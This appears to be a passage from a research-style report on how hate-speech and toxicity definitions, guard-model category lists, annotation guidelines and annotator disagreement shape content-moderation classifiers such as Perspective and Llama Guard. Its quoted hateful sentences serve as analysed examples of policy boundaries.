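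The effect was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic, as it is under a news article. The result may therefore not apply to the comment sections for which Jigsaw built Perspective. On a social feed, though, a filter that makes people lonelier is poorly suited to keeping them in the conversation.

A developer who accepts this evidence can repair the definition in at least two ways. The developer could ask whether a comment is likely to silence the person it targets, or could drop the prediction and object to rudeness itself. Friendly swearing between teammates would be acceptable under the first definition but might count as toxic under the second, so the developer has to decide what is wrong with a toxic comment before annotation can start.

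### Should a hate-speech rule protect every group alike?

A typical hate-speech rule combines a list of protected traits with a list of forbidden attacks. Under Facebook's 2017 rule, a group lost its protection if it was partly defined by an unlisted trait. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes a training slide on which moderators had to choose the protected group from female drivers, black children and white men. The correct answer was white men, because race and sex were on Facebook's list of traits but age and driving were not.

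Under the rule, an attack on a dominant group also counted the same as an attack on a persecuted one. In May 2017, Facebook removed a post that began "All white people are racist" and disabled the account of the poet and Black Lives Matter activist who wrote it, Didi Delgado, for seven days, according to MPR News' *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (2017). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, defended this approach when someone asked why the company's classifiers deleted the phrase "men are trash". He replied that gender is a protected category and asked his audience to imagine the phrase "Muslims are trash" instead, according to a transcript published by The Verge Today (2019).

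#### What the race-blind rule removed

In a 2021 article carried by the Press Herald, the Washington Post reported on internal Facebook documents it had obtained. According to one from April 2020, roughly 90% of the "hate speech" subject to removal expressed contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority about White people and men, though the period this figure covers is unclear. In 2019, however, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful targeted Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people or Jews.

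The symmetric rule only partly explains the lopsided result. Facebook had also decided not to let its software delete many slurs automatically, because the software could not tell abuse from friendly use within a community. The software was also better at finding common, mild phrases such as "men are pigs" than rarer, nastier ones. With a better classifier, the same rule might have produced a much less lopsided result.

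Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 real examples of hate speech. Of the ten rated worst, five targeted Black people and two targeted LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and White people. The team expected resistance from the company's leaders, so it also visited White conservatives in Southern states, and the findings held up there.

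In December 2019 Facebook researchers proposed that software should automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. They hoped to add others later. Facebook would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report everything else to human moderators. Executives rejected the core of the plan in February 2020. They felt it protected too few groups, since it would have ended automatic deletion of attacks on Mexicans and women. A document for Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, also warned that "conservative partners" might object. Facebook's spokesman later said the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals of, for example, contempt for multiracial people. This seems to conflict with the proposal, which included people of mixed race among the five groups.

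Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* that Facebook had adopted a milder version. It scored types of attack by perceived harm, so that removing "Gay people are disgusting" took priority over removing "Men are pigs". It classed contempt for White people, men and Americans as "low-sensitivity". Such posts still broke the written rules and users could still report them, but the software stopped deleting them automatically, which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Facebook's software therefore applied an asymmetric definition of hate speech while the written policy remained symmetric. Facebook announced the change internally to a small group, so a user who read the published policy would not have known about it.

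#### The case for symmetry

Symmetric protection rests on the view that it is wrong to degrade people for a trait they share with millions of others, whatever the group's wealth or history. According to Vanity Fair's account of an internal debate at Facebook, Monika Bickert, who ran the company's content policy, worried that a company that permits dehumanising attacks on a gender will struggle to defend other protected groups from similar attacks. The Butterflies and Wheels blog post *A much-debated topic in Menlo Park* reproduces part of that account.

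There are practical arguments too. A company with one rulebook for billions of people would have to rank groups, and a majority in one country may be a persecuted minority in the next. Any short list leaves out some group with a good claim, as the five-group plan did. People whose group is missing may also stop seeing the rule as fair, and the rule then loses support that the listed groups need.

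#### The case for asymmetry

The opposing argument is that contempt for a group that already faces violence or exclusion can add to a real danger, while the same words about a secure group usually do not. Facebook's survey supports this only for perceived harm. Other internal research found that attacks on women upset users more than attacks on men, and one employee suggested a rule that would remove "Women are scum" but let "Men are scum" stay. Hmm Daily's *The Facebook People Don't Understand Facebook or People* (2019) argued that nobody can understand bigotry without its social and historical context. It added that Facebook had considered context anyway, by worrying about how right-wing critics would react if it treated the sexes differently.

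A symmetric rule also catches people who are describing their own mistreatment. The writer Tamela Gordon ran a closed Facebook group for about 115 Black women, some of whom were dealing with domestic violence. After repeated flags, members learned to avoid phrases such as "men are trash". Nurik (2019), in *Men Are Scum*, interviewed women whom Facebook had censored in similar circumstances. Danielle Citron, a law professor who reviewed the Post's documents, said that people cannot have a conversation about racism if blunt algorithms filter it out.

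The two sides partly disagree about whether the rule is meant to forbid a kind of disrespect, which favours treating all groups alike, or to prevent harm, which justifies treating groups differently when the harm is unequal. They have some common ground in the survey, where a violent comment about White people was among the ten worst. Ranking attacks by type, with violence above contempt whoever the target is, would achieve much of what the critics of equal treatment want without a list of favoured groups. But a platform would still have to decide whether "Gay people are disgusting" and "Men are disgusting", which are the same type of attack, are equally bad. Giving priority to the more harmful one seems well justified when moderators and software can't catch everything, but removing men from the definition is much harder to defend.

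### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, moved the boundary again in January 2025. This time it mainly changed which attacks the rule forbids. It said that it was lifting restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender identity, and that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish groups pushed Meta to crack down on hate speech*. The old rules, in the company's view, were the result of "mission creep". Zuckerberg acknowledged a trade-off: Meta would catch less bad content but would also remove fewer innocent people's posts by accident. (Part of that trade-off came from cutting back automatic detection, a separate decision about enforcement.)

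Training materials that The Intercept obtained, and that Meta did not dispute, show where the new boundary lay.

| Example | Treatment under the new rules |
|---|---|
| "Jews are flat out greedier than Christians" | Allowed |
| "Gays are freaks!" | Allowed |
| "Jewish women are slutty" | Removed, as an insult about sexual immorality |
| A complaint about Jews that includes a particular curse word | Removed |

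The examples are hard to reconcile with any single account of harm. Moderators were to leave up the claim that Jews are greedy, an old antisemitic stereotype, but remove a vaguer complaint because it contained a swear word. The change also affects which labels are correct. In 2020 Facebook had made "Gay people are disgusting" a priority for removal. An annotator who marked "Gays are freaks!" as hateful that year would probably have been right, but the same label would have been an error in 2025.

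Jewish organisations that had lobbied Meta for years were among the critics. Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League, called the changes a significant step back in protecting vulnerable groups. The World Jewish Congress said that relying on users to answer bad posts shifts the work onto the people under attack, and warned of violence. CyberWell, a group that tracks online antisemitism, expected more hate speech, as it had seen on X. Six months earlier, these groups had celebrated a ban on using "Zionist" as a coded slur. Meta did not immediately say whether it would keep that ban.

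Meta's comparison with Congress is a fair argument for allowing political opinions. A platform that removed ordinary arguments about immigration levels would keep its users out of a debate their representatives were having. The comparison is a much weaker argument for allowing "Gays are freaks!", which isn't a position on any policy. A politician who says this in Congress also does so under their own name, in front of voters. The critics' warnings about violence were predictions that nobody could test in the week of the announcement.

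### What guard models count as hateful or unsafe

Guard models usually come with a list of categories. Chance and Chang describe several of these lists. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories from MLCommons, a consortium whose working group included people from industry, universities, policy and civil society. Google's ShieldGemma covers four kinds of harm, including hate speech. OpenAI's moderation service has separate categories for hate and harassment. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but no definition of it.

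Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a Chinese guard model with nine risk areas, divided into 28 categories. One area is called hate speech, but it covers rather different things. The table compares Alibaba's list with the wording that Chance and Chang report for three systems.

| | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | OpenAI | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What "hate" covers | Demeaning or dehumanising people for sensitive personal characteristics | Attacks on identity or protected attributes | Expressing, inciting or promoting hate based on listed traits | Abusive curses, defamation, threats and cyberbullying |
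| Must the attack concern a group trait? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though "harassment" covers any target | No |
| Caste | Fits the general phrase | Fits the general phrase | Named | Not named |
| Defamation | A separate category | Not in the hate policy | Not in the hate or harassment definition | Part of hate speech |
| Slurs | Not named | Racial slurs named | Not named | Fall under insulting language |
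| Reclaimed slurs | Not named | Not named, but positive references to a group are allowed | Not named | Not named |

None of the four definitions mentions reclaimed slurs, so each model has to infer from general wording whether a slur used in solidarity is an attack. Naming a trait can also matter, because a model whose instructions mention "caste" has less to infer than one whose instructions refer only to "sensitive, personal characteristics", especially if few of its training examples came from South Asia.

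The Chinese category is broader than the others because it covers insults to anyone. It may also be narrower in one respect, because a polite claim that one ethnic group is less intelligent than another contains no curse or threat and is not persistent harassment of an individual. That claim might fit a different YuFeng category, which covers ideologies that advocate hatred.

Consider the sentence "Our mayor is a lying crook who takes bribes", and suppose that nobody has proved or disproved the accusation.

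- Under Llama Guard 3, the sentence is not hate, because it mentions no personal characteristic. It may be defamation if it is false, which the model has no way to check.
- It falls outside ShieldGemma's hate policy for the same reason.
- OpenAI's hate category does not cover it, but its harassment category might, since that applies to "any target".
- YuFeng-XGuard could classify it as hate speech, either as insulting language or as defamation.
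- Under Perspective's definition it is certainly rude, and the remaining question is whether it would make anyone leave.

If the writer adds "like everyone of his caste" to the accusation against the mayor, the sentence fits OpenAI's definition of hate, which names caste, and probably Llama Guard's and ShieldGemma's as well. The addition may change nothing for YuFeng-XGuard, which puts defamation under hate speech, so the original sentence could already count. This gives the mayor a protection that the other hate categories reserve for attacks on group traits. The definitions therefore differ on the political question of how freely people may accuse officials of crimes they can't prove.

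#### Borrowed lists

Alibaba's team took the categories for its YuFeng-XGuard classifier from S-Eval, an existing safety benchmark, because a new proprietary standard could have introduced its own biases. A shared list makes systems easier to compare, but it still reflects the value judgments of the people who wrote it. YuFeng-XGuard's list includes content that promotes "extreme selfishness" and content that incites "illegal assemblies". Whether a call to gather in a square counts as incitement to illegal assembly depends on which protests the government permits.

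American companies also borrow from governments, and a company that adopts a government's terrorist list adopts that government's view of which movements people may support. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Meta's policy on dangerous organisations forbade "praise" and "support" for them, and relied heavily on United States terrorist lists to identify them. The lists include Hamas and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, which are political movements with armed wings, so the policy effectively banned many posts endorsing major Palestinian political movements. Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases in which Meta took down or suppressed content, and 1,049 of them involved peaceful support for Palestine. It collected the cases through a public appeal, so they do not show how common such removals were overall.

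Alibaba's team combined examples from many public datasets and relabelled them under a single scheme. Some examples changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, which the team attributed to the sources' different implicit standards. It then dropped some of the inconsistent examples, about 10% of the data. Some of these were no doubt mistakes, but the others were texts that reasonable definitions would classify differently. Removing them makes the training data understate how much those definitions disagree.

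#### How far systems disagree about the same text

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on examples generated from more than 150 real policy documents. Of the unsafe messages based on social media policies, the models flagged between 1.2% (MDJudge 1) and 85.1% (WildGuard). The larger Llama Guard 3 flagged 49.4%, the larger ShieldGemma 29.6% and OpenAI's newer moderation service 14.7%.

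Definitions explain only part of this spread. A weak model will miss texts that its own definition covers, and MDJudge's second version flagged 72.4%. A high figure is not always good, since WildGuard's F1 score of 76 implies that roughly three in ten of its flags were wrong. The cause makes little difference, however, to what a developer's users will see. Policy can also change within one product family. On cases based on the European Union's data-protection law, Llama Guard 2 flagged 60.2% of the violations and Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.4%. A company that upgraded from one to the other could have lost most of its screening for such cases without changing its own rules.

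### When a definition is a legitimate product choice

Differing definitions can be defended as rules that each platform sets for itself. A children's game and a support forum for survivors of abuse need different rules, and nobody expects the New York Times to publish every comment that a gaming site would accept. Policy prompts also make definitions easy to change. Even YuFeng-XGuard, which has a built-in list of categories, lets operators add or redefine them this way.

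The reply works well for a forum whose owner chooses a definition for its members, publishes it and applies it as written. People who dislike the definition can argue with the owner or easily go elsewhere. The owner also knows things about the community that no general definition could include.

A definition works less well outside the setting it was made for. Perspective offered a model that predicted which comments the New York Times' moderators would reject, and Rieder and Skop found that other news outlets used it to promote high-quality discussion. Those outlets adopted the newspaper's idea of quality, along with any hasty or habitual decisions its moderators had made in a decade of tagging. Researchers similarly used Perspective's toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech or political incivility, a practice that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. The resulting findings about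 society depend on a definition chosen for comment sections, where it was reasonable.

A large platform also owes its users better reasons for its rules than a small forum does, because they have few practical alternatives. The women in Gordon's group could in theory have left Facebook, but each would have had to persuade the others to leave too. Users also cannot accept or reject a house rule that exists only in the software, as Facebook's did in 2020.

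Many developers who install a guard model keep the default categories instead of choosing their own. They can find out how the model applies these categories by running a few dozen borderline sentences, like the one about the mayor, through it before launch. The results may differ from what the category names suggest.

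## Annotation guidelines: what annotators are told to look for

A category definition affects a trained classifier only through the labels that annotators produce. Annotation guidelines are the instructions and examples that annotators follow. They usually contain a question, a choice of answers and some explanation of the category. Whoever sets up the task also decides what annotators can see besides the text. Changing any of these can change the labels, even if the published definition stays the same.

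### "And" or "or" in Perspective's instructions

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions to annotators, which Rieder and Skop quote, also begin with rudeness but add "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues interpret this wording to mean that either condition is enough. The examples in the table are invented.

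| Rude? | Likely to make someone leave? | Example | Public definition ("and") | Instructions ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Nobody wants you here, you idiot" | Toxic | Toxic |
| Yes | No | "You lucky bastard, congratulations!" | Not toxic | Toxic |
| No | Yes | "This thread is for bereaved parents. Could everyone else please post elsewhere?" | Not toxic | Toxic |
| No | No | "The council meets again on Tuesday" | Not toxic | Not toxic |

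The two middle comments change label. The note about bereaved parents is courteous, but its whole purpose is to make some people leave, so it would be toxic under the instructions. Most annotators would probably ignore the instructions and mark it as harmless. Because annotators use common sense when an instruction gives a silly result, the labels may match neither text exactly.

"Otherwise" could also mean that rudeness is one way of driving people away and that other ways count too. Every rude comment would then count as likely to make someone leave. Annotators would still label the congratulations toxic without asking whether anyone would leave, so the table would stay the same.

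The mismatch matters more when more comments meet only one condition. Suppose 60 out of 1,000 comments meet both, 40 are only rude and 10 are only likely to make someone leave. The public definition covers 60 comments and the instructions cover 110. A classifier that reproduced its labels perfectly would flag all 110, and 45% of its flags would fall outside the public definition. If rude comments nearly always drive someone away, the gap is much smaller. But the finding that people rated profane posts as more entertaining than milder versions suggests that many rude comments drive nobody away.

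Jigsaw's annotators gave each comment one overall toxicity rating and then marked whether it was obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on an identity. None of these labels shows whether the annotator expected the comment to make anyone leave the discussion, so they could not settle that question even if the company released them all.

The instructions also lower the threshold from "likely" to "somewhat likely" and, like the public definition, do not specify whose departure counts. Annotators were given eight examples, too few to cover many doubtful cases.

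A definition and its instructions should agree whatever one's values, and this mismatch looks like an ordinary drafting error. Jigsaw could have fixed it by changing either text, but choosing which one to change requires a value judgment, because "and" protects friendly swearing, while "or" protects readers from rudeness they would have put up with.

### Asking for beliefs or applying a rule

Perspective's instructions also leave it unclear whether annotators were supposed to give their own opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *descriptive* from *prescriptive* annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators say what they themselves believe, while in prescriptive annotation they apply one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

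Suppose three annotators out of ten mark "We fought hard for queer rights" as hateful. If the annotation was descriptive, the labels record a difference of opinion, and none of the ten is wrong unless someone misread the sentence or chose the wrong label by accident. If it was prescriptive and the guidelines allow reclaimed slurs, the three annotators made a mistake. If it was prescriptive but the guidelines did not mention reclaimed slurs, the disagreement shows their writers what to add.

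Descriptive annotation can show which texts divide people and how views differ between groups. Its labels are hard to use for training a classifier to follow a particular policy, because the annotators weren't asked to follow one. It is also expensive to do well. Röttger and colleagues note that representing opinion about a single text may take dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One project they cite gathered toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

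Prescriptive annotation suits a platform that wants software to apply its policy. The resulting labels mostly reflect the guidelines rather than what the annotators think, so they are a poor measure of public opinion.

Many datasets don't say whether annotators were asked for their own opinions or told to apply a fixed standard, often because the creators never chose between the two. Users of such a dataset cannot tell whether a dissenting label reflects an opinion, a mistake or a gap in the rules. Perspective's annotation scheme has this problem. Jigsaw tested its crowd workers on examples with "correct" answers, which suggests a fixed standard, but gave them a brief definition that left much to their own judgment. A Perspective score is therefore partly a forecast of readers' opinions and partly an estimate of whether a comment breaks a rule.

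#### An experiment with 200 tweets

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
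| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if annotators handed out labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Working backwards from the descriptive group's results, Pₑ was about 0.67, because one of the two labels was much more common than the other. Its kappa was therefore (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) ≈ 0.20. Agreement of 74% sounds respectable, but most of it would have happened anyway.

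Annotators in the control group were asked the same question as the prescriptive group and given a definition of hate speech, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who simply gave their opinion. The same posts also tended to divide both of these groups. Annotators given only a short definition apparently fell back on their own views, and only the detailed guidelines changed that.

This was a small experiment with one set of guidelines, and longer instructions may not always help as much. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a one- or two-sentence definition, such as Jigsaw's, can make annotators apply a common standard. Perspective's eight examples and screening test may have helped, but Jigsaw published too little about its annotation for outsiders to check.

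### How the question changes the label

Even when a rule is clear, a platform can ask annotators about it in more than one way. If it forbids obscene language, for example, it could ask whether a comment contains obscene language or whether the comment breaks the rule against it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that annotators answer these two questions differently, although logically the answers should be the same.

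The researchers invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule named three forbidden features. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or comments and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Twenty people judged each item in each version of the task.

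In the first version, annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing any rule. If an annotator found at least one feature, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the item broke the rule. In the second version, annotators read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

People were more likely to find a violation when they answered questions about features. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, annotators who had read the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present.

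The effect was weakest for the comments, which matter most for moderation. Only 3.5% of individual comments received significantly different judgments in the two versions, compared with 37.8% of the meals. But with 20 people per version, the test could detect only large differences for any single comment.

A lack of context does not explain the gap in judgments. When Balagopalan and colleagues told another group of people judging features that they were helping to decide whether comments were "respectful", the share of comments with significantly different judgments rose from about 4% to 10%. The order of the questions and whether they asked about breaking a rule or complying with it do not explain the gap either.

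The difference carried over to classifiers, and those trained on the feature answers flagged more items that people had judged acceptable under the rule. On the comments, training a small model on rule judgments improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model trained on the feature answers improved accuracy by 2.1%. Results for comments varied considerably between training runs, and some comparisons were not statistically significant. Even so, rewriting one annotation question might improve a classifier more than using a larger model.

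The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they pass judgment. A wrong verdict could harm the person who wrote the comment, whereas a wrong answer about a feature only misdescribes the comment. If so, annotators demand more evidence when a mistake would be worse, as Rudner said scientists must, without being instructed how to weigh the two kinds of error.

It is less clear which answers are right. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the judgments about whether a comment breaks a rule as correct, because the aim is to reproduce how people apply rules. That is reasonable for a forum whose members expect some leniency. The operators of a site for young children might say that a comment either contains obscene language or doesn't, and that annotators who excuse borderline cases are failing to apply the site's rule. The choice of which question to ask annotators therefore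 affects how borderline comments are labeled.

The two papers use "descriptive" differently, which can cause confusion. Balagopalan and colleagues use it for questions about features. By their standard, both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches are descriptive, since an annotator who says that a post meets the criteria for hate speech has not said that it violates a platform's policy.

#### Harm to whom, and in what context

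Guidelines can ask annotators to report their own reaction or to predict someone else's. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) asked for both. Its 637 annotators each saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the prompts that produced them. They rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, on a five-point scale from 0 to 4.

On average, men rated harm to themselves at 0.77 and harm to others at 1.13, while women gave 0.98 and 1.21. The rating for others was also higher in all five ethnic groups, by 0.14 to 0.39 points. Nobody told the annotators who the others were, so they could have pictured the general public, children or a particular minority. The ratings for others may be higher partly because annotators imagined an audience more sensitive than the real one.

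Perspective's instructions raised the same difficulty by asking about "a user". If text annotators behave like these image annotators, Perspective's labels may be somewhat harsher than if the annotators had reported their own reactions. A platform might welcome this, because people who are not bothered by an insult may still know that it would hurt someone else, but it should not describe the labels as what its annotators found toxic.

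Annotators' judgments also depend on how much context they see. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha et al., 2023) reports controlled experiments in which people judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they had contextual information. Context can clear someone, as it would the campaigner who writes about queer rights, but these results suggest that it more often makes a text look toxic, perhaps because an innocent-looking reply can turn out to be a taunt. Perspective's annotators saw each comment alone, so their labels probably contain mistakes in both directions.

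### Cases that the guidelines fail to anticipate

Guidelines often forbid racist abuse without saying what to do when someone repeats the abuse to report it. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans*, studied posts from a neighbourhood social media platform. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent large language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described their own experiences of racism, and so did human users. In a follow-up experiment, witnessing this kind of suppression gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and their place in it.

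Better software alone would not have solved the problem, because people made the same mistake as the software, and a classifier trained on those users' flags would learn to repeat it. Lee and colleagues then tried rewording the platform guideline, with promising results. This suggests that the problem came at least partly from what people thought the rule was for, which is much easier to change than their attitudes.

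A moderator given the rule "no racist language" could easily remove a post in which someone describes being called a racial slur at a bus stop. That removal would clearly be a mistake if the rule were "Do not attack people for their race; you may describe attacks on yourself or others." Röttger and colleagues note that telling annotators a writer's likely dialect is another small change to the instructions that reduces bias without eliminating it.

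Wang and colleagues show in more detail what annotators consider beyond their guidelines. Annotators judged whether images were biased, violent or sexually explicit, and left 5,372 optional comments. Some objected to distorted faces and misplaced limbs, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain, although the instructions didn't cover image quality. Others judged the prompt as well as the image, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One wrote that the image was not harmful "but the prompt definitely is".

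Some of these problems are easy to correct. A developer who wants a rating of violence can add a line telling annotators to ignore technical glitches, and can hide the prompt from them. It is harder to handle cases where annotators concentrated on nudity and overlooked a stereotype in the same image. Wang and colleagues propose asking for a primary and a secondary concern, which would at least record both, but someone must still decide whether a mildly sexual image is worse than a demeaning one.

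The study's design cannot establish the abstract's further claim that guidelines influence which images annotators flag, because everyone received the same instructions. The comments are also an uneven sample, since a third of the annotators wrote none and 90 wrote more than 20 each.

### Language models as annotators

Developers can give annotation guidelines to a language model instead of a person. This makes experiments on wording much easier, because the same model can label the same texts under two sets of instructions without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results. Wang and Song's tests on HateCheck, with and without a definition in the prompt, were in effect such an experiment. The definition left out immigration status, and the Hy4 model applied it literally. A human annotator might have done the same, or might have guessed that the definition's writer had forgotten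 immigrants.

Careful instructions do not guarantee good labels from a model either. To look for moral reasoning in their annotators' comments on images, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, descriptions of six moral concerns with an example of each. They tested it on 5,000 Reddit posts that trained people had labelled. The model found 42% of the posts about care for others and only 20% of those about purity, a concern linked to disgust. It labelled 24.4% of the image comments as containing moral reasoning, but these error rates make that figure a rough estimate. Newer models would probably do better, but a developer would need human labels to check.

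Consistent labels are also weaker evidence of quality when they come from a model than when they come from people. If ten people independently give the same label, that is some evidence that the guidelines are clear, but ten runs of one model may agree only because they repeat the same misreading.

### Do detailed guidelines remove value judgments?

The jump in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 is the best evidence for the view that good guidelines can make annotation objective. Without detailed guidelines, whether a comment is labeled hateful depends heavily on who annotates it, which is hard to defend.

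But kappa measures only how much annotators agree with each other. If the guidelines were reversed, so that every post previously labelled hateful became acceptable and vice versa, and annotators followed them equally well, kappa would still be 0.78. It therefore can't be used to judge which set of guidelines is better.

Under Facebook's 2017 rule, well-trained moderators would all have agreed that white men were a protected group and black children were not. In 2025, moderators trained on Meta's new materials would have agreed that "Gays are freaks!" could stay up. In both cases, high agreement would have shown that the training worked, but it would have given people who think the rule is wrong no reason to change their minds.

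Datasets of clear cases can also produce very high agreement, even with minimal guidelines, as Röttger and colleagues point out. A developer who drops the texts that annotators disagreed on will get a higher kappa, but the remaining dataset will contain little information about the hardest decisions.

Detailed guidelines thus move most of the value judgments from the annotators to the people who write the instructions. Annotators still have to use their own judgment in some cases, because no set of instructions covers every case. The guidelines that a whistleblower shared from Facebook in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. The writers can add rules where annotators disagreed, but each new rule is another choice about what to allow.

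Concentrating these choices risks excluding minority views. If 20 annotators use their own judgment, a minority view will show up in some of the labels. Under prescriptive guidelines, it may disappear completely unless people who hold it had a say in the wording. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this risk, particularly for marginalised groups.

One argument for prescriptive guidelines is that people can read a written rule, find the clause they object to and argue for a different one. That is almost impossible when the standard exists only in the heads of several hundred crowd workers. This argument seems right, provided that the company publishes the guidelines annotators actually use. The public could criticise Facebook's 300 pages of guidelines only because someone leaked them.

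Perspective is a better example, despite its faults. Jigsaw had put part of its annotation scheme online, so researchers could compare it with the public definition and find that "and" in one had become "or" in the other. Hartmann and colleagues want Jigsaw to release the remaining guidelines and the models for each language before the service closes. Outsiders could then check whether annotators working in, say, German or Hindi had the same instructions as those working in English.

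## Annotator disagreement and how it becomes one label

Annotators who follow the same instructions still disagree, but a classifier usually learns from a single gold label for each text, so developers need a rule for combining several answers into one. How well the rule works depends partly on why the annotators disagreed. An annotator who calls a comment toxic when nine others do not may have been careless, may have read an ambiguous comment or instruction differently, or may have a different view of what is acceptable. Developers can discard careless answers and rewrite vague instructions, but neither step resolves a disagreement about values.

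### Telling error from opinion

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) treat disagreement caused by carelessness or unclear instructions as noise, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal. How much there is of each depends on the task. If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has miscounted, but if they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, both may have done the job properly.

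Kraus and Kroll also warn against forcing agreement through ever stricter definitions. They retell the story of a study of television violence whose designers concentrated on getting annotators to agree. The study ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A platform that wanted such a strict rule could accept that result, but it is weak evidence of what viewers find violent.

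Hidden test questions catch the most careless annotators. Davani, Atari and colleagues recruited 1,228 Americans for *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, and 371 of them failed checks that included two openly hateful posts and one plainly harmless one. Excluding those 371 people hardly changed the results.

A subtler method is to ask the same person twice. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou et al., 2021) uses repeat labels to estimate each annotator's stable opinion, the answer that person would give most often if they could judge a comment many times without remembering earlier answers. This was possible because one of Jigsaw's public datasets contained 100,696 repeat labels among its 1.8 million comments.

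The researchers first grouped comments by how evenly annotators had split, since people waver more over borderline cases. In the group where between 55% and 60% of labels were on one side, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. Let *p* be the chance that any single answer departs from the annotator's stable opinion. Two answers conflict when exactly one of them departs, so

0.291 = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

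which gives *p* ≈ 0.18. Now suppose that six out of ten annotators called a comment toxic. If *q* is the share whose stable opinion is "toxic", then

0.6 = *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*,

and *q* is about 0.65. Allowing for wavering makes the majority somewhat larger, but about a third of the annotators still hold the opposite view.

The last step is to compare the classifier's decision with every stable opinion instead of one gold label. A classifier that calls this comment toxic is then right for 65% of people and wrong for 35%. Developers often measure performance with ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Under this comparison, the ROC AUC of a real model trained on Jigsaw's data fell from 0.973 to 0.726. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority would reach only 0.734, which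 the researchers treat as the best possible result, so by this measure a better model could gain at most 0.008.

The same adjustment hardly affected a task about word meanings, where always choosing the majority answer would still agree with 99.7% of stable opinions. The figure was 91.1% for recognising objects in pictures.

Asking annotators the same question again does not reveal every error. An annotator who misunderstands an instruction may misunderstand it the same way each time, so the mistake looks like a stable opinion. Researchers can check for this by rewording the instruction and seeing whether disagreement falls, as it did when Röttger and colleagues gave annotators detailed guidelines. An annotator who changes their answer may be torn and willing to accept either decision, rather than careless. Gordon and colleagues also tested the method on 577 comments that some annotators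 had labelled at least three times. It partly corrected the ROC AUC, bringing it 35.5% closer to the figure based on those fuller records.

For *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) had master's students, mostly from Eastern Europe, relabel 1,983 Wikipedia comments from another Jigsaw dataset. The researchers then examined 60 comments that three students had called toxic and two had not. They found room for subjective judgment in 46 of them, including one that called someone's edits "ridiculous", which insults the work and perhaps the person too. But they considered seven of the 60 definite insults or incitement and four definitely harmless. If the researchers judged those comments correctly, someone had made a mistake in at least 11 of the 60, or 18%.

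### How much people disagree, and what predicts it

Kumar and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and found some disagreement on 85% of them. The figure is high partly because the scale had five points, so "not at all toxic" against "slightly toxic" counted as disagreement, and partly because the researchers oversampled comments likely to divide people.

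People often disagreed even about comments that most of them rated harmless. The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of comments, but all five people agreed on only 28% of these, or about 15% of the whole dataset. About 15% of all comments received five identical ratings, so nearly all the unanimous comments were ones that everybody found harmless.

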